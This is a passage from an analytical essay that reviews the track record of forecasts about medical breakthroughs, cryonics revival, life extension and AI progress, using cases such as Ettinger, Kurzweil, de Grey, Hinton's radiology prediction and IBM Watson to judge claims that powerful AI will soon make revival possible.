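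Some large benefits came later. Genetic studies published around 2008 identified a gene that keeps the fetal form of hemoglobin switched off in adults. In December 2023, American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses CRISPR to disable that gene's activity in blood-forming cells. Scientists had known the molecular cause of the disease since the 1950s, but that knowledge did not lead quickly to a way to fix it.

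Mapping a human brain could follow a similar course. The scanning might finish on schedule, because the project's leaders could measure progress and buy more machines. Working out a person's memories from the map would be a separate problem with no such schedule.

### From discovery to treatment

In a 2003 paper, John Ioannidis and his colleagues measured how often promising discoveries become treatments. They traced 101 articles from leading basic science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, that clearly claimed a finding could lead to a new way to treat or prevent disease. By late 2002, 27 of the findings had led to at least one randomized trial, and 19 had led to a trial with a favorable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was widely used.

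A second paper, published in 2008, examined 32 treatments that highly cited articles had reported to be effective and traced each one back to its first description. The median gap between the first description and the highly cited article was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 14 to 44 years. Later research contradicted or weakened some of the results, and the gaps for those treatments were typically even longer.

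The two papers address different questions. The 24-year delay applies only to ideas that appeared to succeed, not to the many that led to nothing. A forecast of when a particular discovery will help patients has to allow for both the delay and the chance of failure.

AI could reduce the delay without improving the success rate. If research became ten times as fast but AI chose ideas no better than people do, 5 of the 101 findings would still reach patients, but much sooner. That would greatly help medicine in general, because researchers could try ten times as many ideas and keep the ones that worked. It would help less with revival, which requires solving several specific problems, such as removing aldehyde cross-links from a brain. Successes elsewhere, such as a new heart drug, would not replace those solutions.

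### Wrong about what or wrong about when

Some failed forecasts were wrong about what would happen. Magnetic resonance did not replace coronary catheterization, and Darwin and Harris expected surgeons to transplant organs from great apes before they used pigs. Other forecasts were wrong only about the date. In July 2023, American regulators gave full approval to lecanemab, a drug that clears amyloid from the brain and slowed the decline of Alzheimer's patients by 27% in its main trial. This is roughly the kind of treatment that the 2001 panel gave a 30% chance of being in widespread use by 2021.

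Nobody can yet say whether limb regrowth, control of aging and suspended animation will come later than forecast or never happen. The longer researchers go without success, the weaker the claim that the forecasts were only early, but no particular year settles the question.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an online essay, suggests that futurists have generally been good at judging what will become possible but too optimistic about when, while educated opinion at any given time has badly underestimated what would become possible. The essay bases this on an impression from reading many old predictions. Mullins analyzed 423 long-term forecasts from many fields and found that they were as likely to put an event too late as too early. In the medical cases here, however, most of the large errors put the event too early, with the heart valve as the main exception.

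A treatment that arrives 30 years late is useless to someone who died of the disease in the meantime, but a preserved person could in principle wait the extra 30 years if the organization storing them survived. Someone who thinks revival will eventually be possible can therefore take some comfort from this record. However, the claim that revival will come within years of powerful AI is about timing, which these forecasters often got wrong.

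### Whether powerful AI makes the record irrelevant

People who expect early revival can object that these forecasters all assumed that humans would do the research, so their errors are no guide to a world in which millions of AIs do it. The objection is mostly right about that assumption, because none of the forecasts described research on that scale, and the delays that Ioannidis and his colleagues measured come from laboratories run entirely by people.

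Some of the forecasters expected very capable machines. RAND's automation panel gave a median date of 1990 for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer included both high-IQ machines and general immunization in their picture of the year 2000. They had also sent every expert the questionnaires for all six panels, so the people forecasting medical breakthroughs could see the question about IQ tests, but it is unknown whether they took such machines into account. Darwin and Harris expected computers to diagnose and treat patients in ambulances and intensive care units during the 1990s.

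The more important reply is that the forecasters misjudged how much research a problem would take, rather than how fast research would go, because they did not know how complicated the biology was. In the formula for the lag, L = d + N/s, they were wrong about N, the amount of research, while powerful AI increases s, its speed. Nobody in 1971 knew how many different diseases cancer would turn out to be, and few people in 2000 expected common illnesses to involve so many genes. People who estimate how much work revival needs could be wrong in the same way.

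When research is faster, underestimating how much of it a problem needs makes a forecast wrong by fewer years. If someone thinks a problem needs 50 years of ordinary research and it needs 150, the forecast is a century too early. With research ten times as fast, it is only ten years too early. If AI speeds up research that much, errors as large as those in forecasts of a cure for cancer would still make many forecasts of revival within five years wrong, but not all forecasts of revival within a few decades.

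However, this forecaster now has to estimate s and d as well as N. There is no record of how well people estimate the effect of powerful AI on medicine, because no such effect has been observed yet. A forecast that depends on three uncertain quantities should have a wider range of dates than one that depends only on N, including dates much later than optimists usually mention.

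## How past promises of revival and life extension turned out

RAND's panels and the Hudson Institute mostly made forecasts about medicine in general, but a few people have set dates specifically for bringing back the dead, moving a brain into a new body or defeating aging. Their promises are the closest precedents for a forecast of revival within years of powerful AI, although most of them were also raising money or support for the projects whose success they were predicting.

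### Ettinger and the frozen

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher from Michigan, started the cryonics movement with a book he circulated privately in 1962 and published in full in 1964. He forecast how soon society would adopt freezing and how long the frozen would have to wait for revival.

Ettinger was badly wrong about adoption. He wrote that his proposal "may soon become a pivot of personal and national life" (quoted by bheater in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*). According to Song and Dever, he thought freezing might become the standard of care for dying people within about five years. Instead, a few amateur groups froze a few people and relied on their relatives to pay for refrigeration, and the relatives usually stopped paying after a year or two. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) describes how the New York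 society collapsed in 1974 and how nine abandoned bodies were found thawed and decomposed in a California vault in 1979. James Bedford, whom enthusiasts froze in January 1967, is the only person frozen before 1974 who is still in storage. An inspection in 1991 found no obvious deterioration, according to Inside Science.

The Cryonics Society thinks Ettinger went wrong by assuming that entrepreneurs and governments would rush to develop something so obviously desirable. By 1981 the magazine Cryonics was printing advice that societies should plan on cryonics staying small "into the indefinite future". This was a much better forecast, since only several hundred people are in storage worldwide more than 60 years after Ettinger's book.

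Ettinger expected revival to take longer. He imagined "huge surgeon-machines" working for decades or centuries to repair frozen brains, perhaps molecule by molecule. The jacket of the 1965 British edition of his book *The Prospect of Immortality*, probably written by the publisher, put the necessary surgery "fifty, or a hundred, or a thousand years" away. According to Lepore's *The Iceman*, in 2010, when Ettinger was 91, he expected revival in 50 to 200 years. The earliest date had therefore moved from 2015 to 2060. He died in 2011, and his own organization froze him. His forecast of revival hasn't failed, but only because it allowed for such a long wait.

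The idea that AI would make revival possible is as old as cryonics. Shoffstall traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who predicted that computers would bring a second industrial revolution. Ettinger and Evan Cooper, who wrote a similar manifesto at about the same time, expected machines to surpass human intelligence and eventually to reverse any cause of death. Ettinger thought it was only a matter of time before computers would "really think", as Broadly reports. That part of his forecast looks far better now than it did for most of his life. But progress toward thinking machines doesn't show whether they can repair a frozen brain, and nobody could test that while the machines were too weak to try.

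### Drexler's repair machines

The engineer Eric Drexler made Ettinger's idea of surgeon-machines more specific. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized molecular nanotechnology and the idea of using it to repair cells.

In a 1985 talk to life-extension enthusiasts, published as *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler estimated that computer-aided design and robotics would begin to speed up engineering dramatically in "around 20 years, plus or minus 10". This is easy to misquote as a forecast for cell repair, for which he gave no such figure.

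In the same talk, Drexler paraphrased a Genentech researcher's guess that scientists might be able to design proteins from scratch in 10 to 15 years, or sooner. The guess was about two years old by then, so its latest date was 1998. It was roughly right. In 1997 researchers used a computer to design the entire sequence of a small protein that folded as intended, and in 2003 David Baker's group made one with a shape unknown in nature. Drexler saw protein design as the first step towards machines that could build almost anything, but the later steps have not happened.

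Around 2018, the Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote Drexler's vision, reviewed its predictions and found that people in the field had generally avoided giving dates. Drexler made the clearest statement in 1994, when he said it was "conservative" to plan on 20 years if you were hoping for the benefits and on 10 if you were worried about a competitor getting there first. These were sensible planning assumptions, allowing for delay in the first case and an early arrival in the second, but not quite predictions. Still, both periods had passed without any sign that anyone was close. The institute's reviewer wondered whether the technology would always appear to be about 20 years away.

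### Parnia and survival after cardiac arrest

In 2013 Sam Parnia, a specialist in resuscitation, argued that doctors could bring back many more patients who had only just died, and that doing so was "just a matter of training and equipment", according to The Bend Bulletin's *Resuscitating someone, hours after a heart stops?* (2013). He told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* the same year that in 20 years it might be possible to restore people to life 12 or even 24 hours after death.

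Parnia's wording makes his claims sound closer to revival than they are. He said that cardiac arrest "is the same as death", and by that definition hospitals had been bringing back dead people for half a century, every time they successfully resuscitated a patient.

Survival has improved unevenly since then. About one in ten Americans whose hearts stop outside a hospital and who are treated by an ambulance crew survives to go home, much the same as in 2013. Patients whose hearts stop inside a hospital do better. Their survival rate, adjusted for how ill they were, rose from about 14% in 2000 to 22% in 2009, and about a quarter were surviving by the late 2010s. Much of that improvement came before Parnia's interviews.

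Two trials tested the kind of equipment Parnia had in mind, a heart-lung machine for use when ordinary resuscitation fails. In a Minneapolis trial published in 2020, 6 of 14 patients treated with the machine survived to leave the hospital, compared with 1 of 15 who received standard care. In a larger trial at ten Dutch hospitals, published in 2023, 20% of patients in the machine group were alive with good brain function after 30 days, compared with 16% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The Minneapolis team was unusually fast and experienced, so Parnia seems to have been right that training and equipment matter, but both are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

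Parnia's longer-range suggestion runs until 2033. Even in the pig experiments with a liver in the circuit, brain waves did not last after an hour without blood flow, so recovery after 12 hours at body temperature would require an enormous improvement. When WPR interviewed Parnia more recently, it still described him as believing that major advances were close.

### Canavero, Bioquark and Itskov

The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero set a much shorter deadline. In 2013 he published an outline of a human head transplant, and in 2015 he announced that he would perform one in 2017. His volunteer was Valery Spiridonov, a Russian man with a muscle-wasting disease. The hardest step would be reconnecting the spinal cord, since surgeons cannot repair even a patient's own cord once it is severed. When the American surgeon Robert White transplanted a monkey's head in 1970, he left the cord unconnected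 and the animal was paralyzed.

In November 2017 Canavero announced that colleagues in China had completed the first human head transplant, but they had operated on two corpses. He said an operation on a living person was imminent. Spiridonov withdrew, and no such operation has followed. A rehearsal on corpses can test whether surgeons can join the parts in time, but not whether the patient would wake up or move.

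In 2016 the American company Bioquark announced a trial with an Indian partner that would try to reverse brain death in 20 patients, using stem cells, injected peptides, lasers and nerve stimulation. Its chief executive, Ira Pastor, hoped to see results within two or three months. Indian authorities stopped the trial that November because it lacked the required approval. In 2017 Pastor said the work would move to Latin America, but the company never published results from any patient. Nobody had shown that this combination of treatments worked in brain-dead animals, so regulation was probably not the main obstacle.

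In 2011 Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative, which promised advances in four stages. By 2020 people would control a robotic body with their thoughts, and by 2025 surgeons would transplant a dying person's brain into such a body. By 2035 a personality would be transferred to an artificial brain, and by 2045 people would have bodies like holograms.

Staged deadlines let others check a plan before its final date. Itskov's first stage, a complete robotic body controlled by a person's mind, was only partly achieved. Paralyzed people with brain implants were moving robotic arms by 2012, and in 2019 a French team reported that a man had used an implant to walk in a robotic suit suspended from the ceiling. The 2025 deadline passed without a brain transplant of any kind. The deadlines for the later stages have not passed, but those stages were supposed to build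 on the one that failed.

### De Grey and the defeat of aging

Aubrey de Grey, a British theorist of aging, treats aging as several kinds of damage that medicine could repair periodically. In 2004 he wrote for the BBC that the first person to live to 1,000 "might be 60 already". Nobody can confirm this before 2944, so his shorter-term forecasts are more useful for judging his record.

In a 2005 talk, de Grey proposed a test in which researchers would take mice that normally live three years, leave them untreated until they were two, and then triple the time they had left. He thought this could happen within about ten years if the work was well funded. He gave even odds that comparable treatments for people would follow within another 15 years, or by about 2030.

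No team had passed the mouse test by 2015. De Grey could fairly answer that his forecast depended on funding, and that he received only a small part of the roughly $100 million a year he wanted. But a forecaster who sets this condition can always blame failure on a lack of money, unless someone provides the full amount and teams still fail the test. In 2021 de Grey gave even odds of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036. The milestones aren't exactly the same, but this suggests that his predicted date had slipped by about 6 years in 16, so it was still getting closer.

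### Kurzweil's date and his score

Ray Kurzweil's date slipped faster. In a 2001 essay he wrote that medicine would be adding "more than a year every year within ten years", which would mean reaching longevity escape velocity by 2011. By 2016 he was giving 2029. The programmer Dan Luu points out in a review of futurists' predictions that the date moved by more than a year for each year that passed (18 years in 15). It has been fairly stable since then, and in his 2024 book Kurzweil gave about 2030 for the most diligent people.

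The 2011 version of this forecast failed, but the 2029 date has not yet passed. Kurzweil based the forecast on his claim that annual gains in life expectancy were accelerating, from a few days in the 18th century to a couple of weeks in the 19th and "almost a half a year" by 2001. Luu found that the actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth since 1950 had been steady or slowing. Much of the worldwide gain also came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the healthiest people can live.

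Kurzweil's starting figure made the goal of adding a year of life expectancy every year look much closer than it was. He started from a gain of half a year per year, which only had to double, but the true American gain was about a fifth of a year, which had to grow fivefold. American life expectancy was about 77 in 2001 and 79 in 2011, and it was still about 79 in 2024.

Powerful AI might break this trend, which is a reasonable argument for taking the 2029 forecast seriously, but Kurzweil made a different argument in 2001. The forecast will also be hard to check in 2029, because official life expectancy is calculated from current death rates and so leaves out the effects of future treatments. If Kurzweil said in 2030 that diligent people had reached escape velocity, it might take decades to prove him wrong.

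Kurzweil is often introduced as a forecaster with an 86% success rate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whom Luu quotes, says that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and scored 7% of them as accurate.

Counting slightly late predictions as correct explains little of this gap, since Kurzweil's score would still be 78% without the 12 that were "essentially correct". A larger reason is that the two scores cover different predictions. The 147 come from Kurzweil's own 2010 review of what he had said about the world of 2009, whereas the Wikipedia list drew on several of his books. A forecaster who made ten safe predictions about cheaper computers, all correct, and ten bold ones about medicine, two of them correct, would score 60% overall, but 20% is the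 relevant figure for someone deciding whether to believe the next medical prediction. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly because Caplan bets against other people's extreme predictions.

Vague wording accounts for more of the gap. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 bioengineered treatments would have greatly reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease. Over that decade the American death rate fell by about 30% for heart disease and 14% for cancer. A generous judge could call the prediction correct, but a strict one would object that 14% isn't a great reduction and that much of the progress came from less smoking and from ordinary drugs such as statins.

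Neither score is neutral, because Kurzweil graded his own predictions and Luu, a strict judge working alone, already doubted Kurzweil's methods. The researcher Stuart Armstrong organized a fairer test by asking volunteers to grade the predictions. They judged fewer than half of those for 2009 to be true or mostly true, and most of those for 2019 to be false. Their score for the 2009 predictions was well below Kurzweil's 86% but well above Luu's 7%.

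Luu gave other well-known futurists similarly low scores, with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon. The people who did better, such as the engineer Steve Yegge at 50%, knew their subject in detail and learned from their mistakes. The poor forecasters tended to apply one big idea, most often exponential progress, to everything and to keep using it after it had failed.

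### Which promises failed

The table sorts the promises by how they stood in December 2026.

| Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ettinger: freezing becomes standard care | about 1969 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: longevity escape velocity | 2011 | Failed |
| De Grey: old mice have their remaining lives tripled | about 2015 | Failed, without the funding he had specified |
| Bioquark: results from reversing brain death | 2016 | Failed |
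| Canavero: head transplant on a living person | 2017 | Failed |
| Itskov: human brain moved into a robotic body | 2025 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | Failed |
| Genentech researcher, cited by Drexler: protein design | about 1998 | Partly right |
| Itskov: robotic body controlled by thought | 2020 | Partly right |
| Parnia: better training and equipment save many more | none given | Partly right |
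| Kurzweil: longevity escape velocity, revised | 2029 | Open |
| Parnia: recovery 12 to 24 hours after death | 2033 | Open |
| Itskov: personality moved to an artificial brain | 2035 | Open |
| De Grey: even odds of escape velocity, revised | 2036 | Open |
| Ettinger: revival of the frozen | 2060 or later | Open |

Nine of these promises had deadlines that have passed; seven failed and two were partly right. Both of the partly right promises extended something that researchers or doctors could already do to some degree, such as altering a protein or restarting a heart. Most of the failed promises required a step that nobody had managed even in an animal, and revival also requires such a step.

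These nine promises are famous for being bold, so their zero successes are not a sound base rate. A list of famous promises leaves out the many researchers who made cautious forecasts or none. Luu tried to reduce this problem by starting with Wikipedia's list of futurists instead of choosing futurists personally, but people get onto that list by being famous.

People also remember forecasts selectively. Kurzweil's supporters repeat his successes, while his critics repeat the escape velocity date he missed. Critics of cryonics remember Ettinger's hopes for the 1960s and forget that he thought repair might take centuries. The failures are better evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a confident near-term date from someone promoting the project deserves very little weight.

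### Whether forecasters choose dates they will live to see

Someone who badly wants to avoid death has a motive to believe that the cure will arrive in time. The writer Kevin Kelly named this tendency the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn 70. According to Kelly, the dates matched. Her evidence came from a talk about a small group, mostly colleagues, so it is more a striking observation than a proper study.

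The forecasters here fit the pattern fairly well.

| Forecast | Age when made | Wait in years | Age at the promised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 53 | 10 | 63 |
| Kurzweil, 2016 | 68 | 13 | 81 |
| De Grey, 2005 | 42 | 25 | 67 |
| De Grey, 2021 | 58 | 15 | 73 |
| Itskov, 2011 | 31 | 34 | 65 |

Each man could reasonably hope to be alive on his promised date, and the youngest predicted the longest wait. However, there are only three of them, all well known for wanting to live much longer. Kurzweil's predicted wait also grew slightly as he aged, although wishful thinking should have shortened it. The pattern could arise without wishful thinking, because people who expect aging to be cured in 200 years have less reason to devote their careers to it.

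The best evidence against the bias comes from a larger set of forecasts about AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared predicted dates for human-level AI with each forecaster's life expectancy. They found no sign that the dates clustered near the end of the forecasters' lives. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the forecaster's age. A date in that range is near enough to be exciting but too distant to be proved wrong soon. This explains Drexler's and Parnia's 20-year forecasts at least as well as a wish to be rescued does. But most people who predict AI do not expect it to save their lives, so the bias might still affect forecasts about aging.

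Supporters of cryonics also want revival, but they can wait longer for it. At 91, Ettinger expected to wait at least 50 years, and Merkle, who was born in 1952, suggests checking the results in about 2125. Most biostasis practitioners also put reversible human preservation decades away. These distant dates are consistent with the lifetime bias if people only need the technology that saves them to arrive before they die, since for a cryonicist that technology is preservation. Ettinger's most overoptimistic forecast was about how soon freezing would be available to everyone. But Kurzweil and de Grey have both arranged to be cryopreserved, so having a backup evidently does not stop people from predicting an early cure.

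The age test is not much help in judging forecasts that rely on powerful AI. A 43-year-old who expects most diseases to be cured by 2036 would probably live to see 2060 as well, so self-interest gives little reason to choose the earlier year. The test is more informative for forecasters in their seventies and eighties, because a ten-year delay could determine whether help arrives in time to save them.

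## How forecasts about AI turned out

A forecast that powerful AI will soon make revival possible depends on when such AI arrives and how quickly medicine can use it. For decades, the best-known forecasts of what AI would be able to do predicted advances too early, but in the last few years most have predicted them too late. The best-known forecasts of what AI would do in medicine have continued to predict advances too early.

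### Fifty years of early dates

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of judges into taking it for a person after five minutes of typed conversation. Language models were passing this test easily by 2025, so his date was about 25 years too early. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but this didn't happen until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

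Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. They took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, mostly ones from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding and interest collapsed. Both the failed predictions and the later ones tended to put AI about 20 years away.

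The paper's well-known finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it showed whether the person making a prediction was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert opinion. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

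| Forecasters | Put AI 10–25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people who had made human-level AI their goal were the most likely to expect it soon, though the groups are small. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that published forecasts tend toward early dates because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. A 1972 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie fits this explanation. Most of the computer scientists who answered thought human-level AI would take around 50 years or more, so the profession was much more cautious than its famous members.

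Someone who always says "20 years" will be wrong for decades and then right. A 2010 forecast of human-level AI by 2030 looks far more reasonable today than Simon's forecast did in 1985, even if both came from the same kind of guess. A forecast of revival in 20 years could therefore be right despite the early failures. But those failures show that people tend to choose that number whatever the evidence, so the forecast is very weak evidence of when revival will be possible.

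Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which mainly takes time and money, from "insight", which requires new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well by comparing it with similar projects, but they can hardly predict insight at all. The paper's example of insight is the solution of a famous mathematical problem. Revival needs both. Scanning a whole human brain is mostly grind, but nobody yet knows how to read a memory from the scan.

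### When forecasts became too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimated that developments they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

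The table shows some of the forecasts. Todd made the first two in August 2025, and they were more optimistic than most.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
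| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached roughly that level more than three years early. He says he was wrong partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

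The largest errors were about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasters had already underestimated AI's mathematical ability before July 2025, when it achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters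 had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

This was the kind of progress that Armstrong and Sotala thought nobody could date, and it came decades sooner than most researchers expected. Early revival also requires discoveries nobody can foresee, as people who doubt it often point out. That is a good reason for a wide range of dates, including early ones, since the discoveries could come sooner than expected. But biology may not follow the same course as mathematics, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for cells to grow.

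Todd is not neutral. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But the main figures are easy to check, and most of them are evidence against his own forecasts as well as his critics'.

His claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress needs qualifying. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through a newsletter and posts about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 88% on a programming test, where the result was 81%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where it was 82%. So people who followed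 AI closely could predict test scores fairly well a year ahead. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and shows a much worse record. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and only the one about the mathematics gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Five predictions are very few, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true a year late, which explains much of the difference from Todd's view of company leaders. For someone waiting for revival, a one-year delay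 would matter far less than whether the prediction came true at all.

### Why experts still expect a long wait

Given this record, some experts' dates for broader abilities seem surprisingly late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

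Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The definition accounts for part of the delay. The AI must beat those professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation, so a single difficult occupation could delay the date by years. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as a human worker. An AI can score high on FrontierMath without meeting any of these conditions. Epoch AI similarly points out that tests of AI research give clear feedback on well-defined problems, whereas real projects involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

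The dates may also be too late. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured a new model at 3.1 hours. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress in programming. The median expert had expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, but a model did so soon after the survey closed.

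The 2050 and 2047 dates are not forecasts of powerful AI as Amodei defines it. An AI that did biology and engineering better than any Nobel Prize winner might be enough to start work on revival, even if it was a poor lawyer. But an AI that only matched a 90th-percentile biologist would fall well short of Amodei's definition. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts disagree about AI's wider effects than evidence that revival research must wait until mid-century.

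### Hinton and the radiologists

Nobody seems to have scored a large set of forecasts about AI in medicine. The AI Forecast Ledger has settled only one, by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases, some of which are famous because the forecast was wrong.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding "It might be 10 years". Both deadlines have passed.

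This forecast was badly wrong about employment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Minnesota grew by 55%. According to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's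 forecast was about radiologists.

Hinton did much better on what AI could do. In 2025 he said he had been speaking only about analyzing images.

*AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a September 2025 essay by the researcher Deena Mousa, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models, and several companies' models beat radiologists on standard tests.

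Those results did not carry over fully to hospitals. Most models look for a single condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital whose data the developers did not use. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Rules and incentives also favor keeping a doctor involved. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Reading scans took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. As scanning became faster and cheaper, doctors ordered more scans, which made radiologists busier.

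Doctors can also adopt a tool quickly and gain little from it. In 1998, regulators approved software for finding breast cancer on mammograms, after trials in which doctors did better with it. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 clinics were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who studied 43 clinics found that those using the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

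### IBM Watson and Isomorphic Labs

In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon applied it to cancer. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it would use Watson in its mission to eradicate the disease. The center spent about $62 million on the project and shelved it before doctors used the system in routine care.

IBM developed another product, Watson for Oncology, with a New York cancer hospital and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations by the system. IBM had trained it largely on hypothetical patients. In 2022 IBM sold much of its health business. Watson's ability to answer quiz questions had been a poor predictor of whether it could make sense of medical records and choose treatments.

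Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and first aimed to start human trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year, according to *谷歌系公司拿下AI制药最大单轮融资* (刘, 2026). On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, but described its results as preclinical and said the money would help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials".

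A delay of about a year is common in drug development, and other companies already had AI-designed drugs in trials. But Isomorphic was late in reaching its first human trial even though it had some of the best AI in biology, had plenty of money, and didn't have to persuade hospitals to change how they worked. Most of the unavoidable waiting in drug development begins with that first trial.

### What this means for the date of revival

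Recent progress in AI is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than most experts did a few years ago. This brings revival closer too, but by fewer years. If AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2045, human researchers will have had 17 fewer years to study preservation and the brain, leaving more work for the AI. This raises N by 17 years in the formula L = d + N/s. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the lag grows by 1.7 years, so revival comes 15.3 years earlier.

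The delay that AI cannot remove, d, could take away much more of the gain. If it were ten years longer than expected, revival would come only about five years earlier. The FrontierMath results provide almost no evidence about the lag, so someone who moves their date for powerful AI forward because of them should check whether their estimate of the lag still makes sense.

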